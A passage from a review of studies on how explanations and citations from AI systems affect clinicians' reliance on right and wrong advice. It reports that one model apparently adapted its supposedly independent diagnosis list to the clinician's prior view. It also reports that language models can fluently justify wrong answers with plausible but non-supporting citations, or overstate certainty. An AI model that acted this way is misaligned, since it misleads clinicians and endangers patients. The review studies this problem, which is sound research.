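|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | The same clinicians | Heat map | +2.3 |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | Heat map | +0.8 |
| Lung lesions | Radiologists | Heat map | +4.7 |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 116 clinicians | Named features and regions | +0.9 |
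| Melanoma, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Named features and regions | +2.8 |

Only the gains for lung lesions and in the 2025 melanoma study were clearly more than chance. Concept-level explanations did no better than heat maps, but this comparison isn't firm because the tasks, participants and measures of accuracy differed too much, and no experiment showed both kinds of explanation for the same cases. In the brain scan study, the AI's predictions had already raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, so an explanation had less room to improve it.

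The case for clinical concepts is stronger on acceptance, but even there the format of an explanation may matter more than its wording. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested two attribution methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1, with medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But once the researchers accounted for format, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart, so people apparently preferred text to charts, whatever the content.

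Comparisons between clinical concepts and word scores often change the format along with the content. The CHiRPE experts, for instance, preferred sentences and narratives to charts and highlighted words, but the concept-based formats also had more text. A fair test would present both as sentences, comparing, for example, "The words 'killing myself' raised the score most" with a sentence about item 2 of the C-SSRS.

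How much clinicians trust a display can also be a poor guide to whether it reveals errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used three kinds of explanation for a model that assesses how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the one that followed clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort. An abstract display was the hardest to interpret and often undermined their trust, partly because it exposed errors in the model's overall decisions. A hospital that chose the most popular display would probably reject the abstract one. A simpler display let radiologists check individual lesions, which exposed local mistakes but not faults in how the model combined the findings.

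To test whether clinical concepts improve decisions, an experiment would have to show clinicians the same wrong advice with a heat map, with named concepts and with no explanation. It should also include more than one kind of error, because a list of C-SSRS items can reveal that the model misread a sentence but not that its label depends on the heading.

### Reviews of explanation and trust

Systematic reviews have mostly had to combine studies of trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. As Kelly and colleagues summarize it, the review concludes more broadly that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust,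 while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or lower it.

Counting studies in this way doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and it treats different kinds of evidence alike. One of the imaging studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan. Those who found AI results more explainable were more willing to trust and use them, but this is a link between two opinions, and physicians who already like AI may answer both questions favourably. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. A third, with 13 radiologists, used confidence as a stand-in for trust. None of these measures shows whether the extra trust was deserved.

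The 2026 imaging review also rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. It judged the most rigorous of these to be an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation types. Counterfactuals did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and counterfactuals might do less well with clinicians, since several of the German heart specialists misread a table of them.

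Another of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. In the neurosurgeons' experiment, also among the eight, a similar heat map did not significantly improve diagnosis.

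## Experiments on explanations and citations from language models

A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Suppose the charity's model labels the forum post "no concern". A heat map would shade a few words and might leave the clinician puzzled. In a written explanation, the model could state that the author describes exhaustion and poor sleep, has no method in mind, and is close to a sister. Each point has some basis in the post, but the conclusion is dangerously wrong. Many systems also cite sources, so the clinician may see a genuine passage from a guideline beside the wrong answer.

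Clinicians defer to wrong advice even when it isn't written in prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review calls it plausible that fluent language makes such deference more likely, but it found no studies that tested this directly.

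In an early study, *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) asked three experienced doctors whether they agreed with diagnoses based on patients' complaints. The doctors agreed significantly more often after reading a language model's explanation, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. Because doctors can agree with a wrong diagnosis, the study could not show whether the explanations helped.

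In a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model alone scored higher than they did. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model do better on average on several measures of diagnosis, but results vary widely and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias. These averages also do not show how clinicians perform when the model is wrong.

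### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues examined this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives the ten most relevant passages to a language model, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, in three steps:

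1. The physician answered alone.
2. She saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage supported the answer.
3. She kept or changed her own answer.

CORA gave only its chosen option and the passages, with no written argument. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings. The errors were CORA's own, and the invitation did not warn physicians to expect any.

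Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. With CORA's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The table divides the disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
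|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Adding across each row gives the two measures of appropriate reliance:

RAIR = (93 + 17) ÷ (121 + 50) = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

RSR = (8 + 23) ÷ (23 + 25) = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

These seemingly balanced overall figures combine two very different situations. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when none did.

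Those 17 cases account for most of the 23 correct answers that physicians abandoned. The other six must have come from questions on which CORA agreed with the physician, who changed her answer anyway. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases.

The counts also show that the physicians did worse with CORA than CORA did alone. CORA was wrong on 92 of the 736 decisions, 48 where the physician was initially right and 44 where the physician was initially wrong too, so it was right on 644 (87.5%). The physicians' reliance on CORA therefore did not meet Schemmer and colleagues' stricter definition of appropriate reliance.

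### Why a supportive citation is persuasive

Apparent support from a passage was a useful sign that CORA's answer was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority view. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one passage seemed to support its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. But most questions were in the first group, and the percentages correspond to 11 wrong answers with apparent support and 13 without. A physician who trusted every answer with apparent support would therefore have accepted nearly half of CORA's mistakes.

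A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact that makes the answer correct. Quotations from a patient can have the same problem. The forum model could support "no concern" by accurately quoting the author's words, "I haven't thought about how". That sentence is evidence against a plan, but it does not show whether the author has suicidal thoughts.

### What the citation study cannot show

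The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so their ratings may partly result from the answer having persuaded them. A physician who already doubts her own answer may rate a vague passage as supportive, while one who is certain may dismiss it. Asking physicians to judge the passage separately from the answer could reduce this problem but not remove it.

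No group saw CORA's answers without citations. The physicians might have abandoned at least as many right answers if they had seen only the letter of the option CORA chose. The study therefore shows that physicians deferred to wrong advice that appeared to be supported, but not that adding citations caused them to defer.

The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise because they come from only 23 and 25 decisions. For example, 34.8% resisted wrong advice that appeared to be supported, with a 95% interval of 17.2% to 52.6%.

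Every physician answered alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question again. There is some evidence against this, since all 110 corrections were on questions that CORA got right. In the 44 decisions where CORA and the physician's first answer were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt, though those questions may have been harder.

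Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, chose the answers. Stronger models make fewer mistakes. With the same search system, GPT-5 answered 93.0% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. It is unclear whether a stronger model's remaining mistakes would be easier to spot or would come with more convincing passages. The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only the 45.5% of the original set for which its search program classified the evidence it found as sufficient.

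### Step-by-step reasoning against a list of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment that varied the form of the explanation shown to American radiologists. Each of the 101 participants typed a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, which included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

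The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, depending on whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. For the list, only the first entry counts.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
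| Followed a right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only chain of thought gave a clear gain over working without AI. It also outperformed the diagnosis alone by 7.2 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

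Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who read a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). One would expect the opposite if they had checked the reasoning closely, although some may have recognized the diagnosis themselves and ignored the text.

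Part of chain of thought's advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis out of 20 right when prompted to reason step by step than it did in the plain format, which could account for several of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with chain of thought, and chain of thought had no significant advantage. However, it remained ahead in a regression that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the model was right.

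The poor result for the list is striking because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. The first entry was wrong in seven cases, and most answers in those cases matched it, even though the right diagnosis appeared further down the list in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The comparison is still uncertain because the formats produced different errors. The chain of thought was wrong in only four cases, and those errors may have been less convincing. The radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful, so their ratings did not reveal the difference.

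*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gives another reason to doubt that written reasoning protects clinicians. In the study, lists of diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output removed much of this benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can also plant errors in the advice, as the *JAMA* trial did with its biased X-ray models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians received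 unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These figures average the flawed and sound cases. If the planted errors did no harm on the three sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points, twice the average. The true loss could be different, since a physician who noticed one error might have started to distrust good advice too.

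About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after training. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians who received flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

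*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports how often clinicians accepted right and wrong advice separately. The 59 nurses and 9 physicians were recruited through an online panel that did not verify their licences. Each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. They accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

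Participants also rated how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale. Participants evidently suspected a problem more often than they acted on the suspicion. A hospital that relied on a trust questionnaire would conclude that its staff could tell good advice from bad, and would miss that they had accepted half of the bad advice.

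Some clinicians who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happened in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. An assistant listened to each consultation and generated diagnoses with brief reasons, but the physicians saw them in only about half of the consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not.

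The visible suggestion therefore seems to have added about 17 points, not 56, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The same caution applies to the radiology experiment, where nobody recorded what the radiologists would have diagnosed without the model. Overall, the assistant helped physicians include the right diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

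### Ignoring good advice in real clinics

Clinicians who are given written cases have little to do except consider the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in working clinics, where clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. The software raised a red alert when the language model classified something in the patient's record as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. These results suggest that, in some settings, an explanation needs to make good advice easier to accept as well as bad advice easier to reject.

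A measure that counts only accepting or rejecting advice also misses partial adherence. A clinician might be right to order the suggested test but not prescribe the drug. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task are too narrow to show when such software is useful. They have a point, but a hospital still needs to know what its clinicians do when the advice is wrong.

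Evidence from real care is also harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But physicians could have adopted a few wrong assessments without the classifier detecting it, and the analysis did not compare how they responded to right and wrong assessments.

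### Visible tool use and physicians' trust

Language models that developers call agentic can search the literature, use a clinical calculator or analyse part of an image while they work on a case. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reported how physicians responded to seeing these steps. The study compared OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o, which gave answers without reasoning. Three physicians reviewed the outputs for 315 cases with images.

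One case involved a woman with a very fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it searched for whether adenosine is safe in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and recommended verapamil, which was the reference answer. A physician could follow each step and look up the guideline.

The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 84.1% of all cases and 89.6% of treatment cases. The researchers most often attributed this preference to citations of literature and guidelines (44.9% of the cases where physicians preferred it), followed by attention to the relevant part of an image (26.0%) and self-correction (24.9%). When physicians rejected the reasoning, the most common causes were circular or excessive reasoning (42%) and misapplied evidence (30%).

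The physicians ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, which measures trust and stated intention rather than reliance. They did not diagnose the patients themselves first or make a decision afterwards, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the results. Yan and colleagues call the rankings "behavioral trust", although they observed no behaviour other than the ranking itself.

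They also report "over-reliance" on 23.9% of the wrong answers from o3 with tools, because physicians ranked 49 of them first. But physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even when all three were wrong, so a physician who would have rejected them all in practice could still count as over-reliant. This matters because o3 with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases. The physicians did rank its answer first in nearly all the cases where it was right, so their preferences were related to accuracy. The study does not show whether they would have used a wrong answer with a convincing citation, which is where the CORA physicians made mistakes.

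### Asking for the clinician's view first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the AI is. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the model's belongs to the first group.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the clinician or the model gives diagnoses first. Of the 70 American clinicians using a customized GPT-4 or ordinary references, one group saw the model's diagnoses first and another gave their own first. Both of these groups then saw a summary of where they and the model agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis. Scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared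 with 75% for clinicians using ordinary references. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the clinician-first group.

Answering before seeing the AI's analysis therefore gave clinicians no advantage in accuracy, but it revealed how often their scores fell afterwards. In the clinician-first group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose after clinicians saw the analysis in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. The trial did not plant errors or report separate results for wrong advice, so it cannot show which order helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

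Letting the clinician go first also had an unexpected effect on the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers checked whether the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of clinician-first cases but only 3% of AI-first cases, even though clinicians in the AI-first group had already read the list. The model seems to have adapted its list to the clinician's diagnoses, much as other models adopted the answer in a hint. A safer design would record the clinician's view but withhold it from the model until the model had produced its own list.

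The CORA physicians also answered first but still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when CORA disagreed. Other ways of making users think have mixed results. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes experiments in which users had to read, highlight or formulate something before accepting a language model's output, and notes that such measures can make automation bias worse.

### Quoting the source

Clinicians like it when a model quotes its source, which gives them something to check. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* summarizes a randomized study of UroBot, a system for urological cancers that names its sources. Its verifiability score was 84%, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and physicians trusted it more. But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% compared with 50%), so the sources may not explain the extra trust. Chanda and colleagues cite a study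 in which citations raised trust among people without expertise even when the citations were random.

As safeguards, CORA already quoted the passage, highlighted the relevant sentences and made physicians assess every source before they could change their answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest also warning the physician when the search found little and marking whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. They have not yet tested these ideas in their system, and the second depends on a program that can make a distinction the physicians often missed.

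They also propose an experiment to determine how citations affect physicians' decisions. It would pair right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, a passage on the same topic that does not support it, a passage that contradicts it, or no passage. If physicians abandoned more right answers when a wrong one came with an on-topic passage than when it came with no passage, the citation would be the cause.

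### Showing uncertainty and arguing both sides

A display of uncertainty could warn clinicians which answers to check, but only if the model expresses its uncertainty accurately. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* examined whether GPT-5 stated guideline recommendations with more certainty than the evidence justified. The model did better when told to match its wording to the strength of each recommendation. The study analysed the model's wording, not clinicians' decisions. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, showing the classifier's certainty did not change clinicians' trust. None of the language model trials above compared the same advice with and without a measure of confidence, so they do not show whether such a measure helps clinicians reject errors.

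A model that argues both sides would give the forum clinician the case for "ideation" and the case for "no concern", perhaps without recommending either. This is close to a proposal called evaluative AI, in which the person weighs the evidence. The summary that Everett and colleagues showed clinicians included points for and against each diagnosis, but both groups saw it, so its separate effect is unknown. The ranked list in the radiology experiment gave several options and did badly, but it included a reason for each diagnosis and showed which one the model ranked highest. Neither trial tested two opposing arguments without a recommendation. Such a display would at least give the clinician more than a single fluent account to read. It could also make a clear case look doubtful, because a language model can write a plausible argument for "no concern" about a post whose author says she thinks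 about killing herself.
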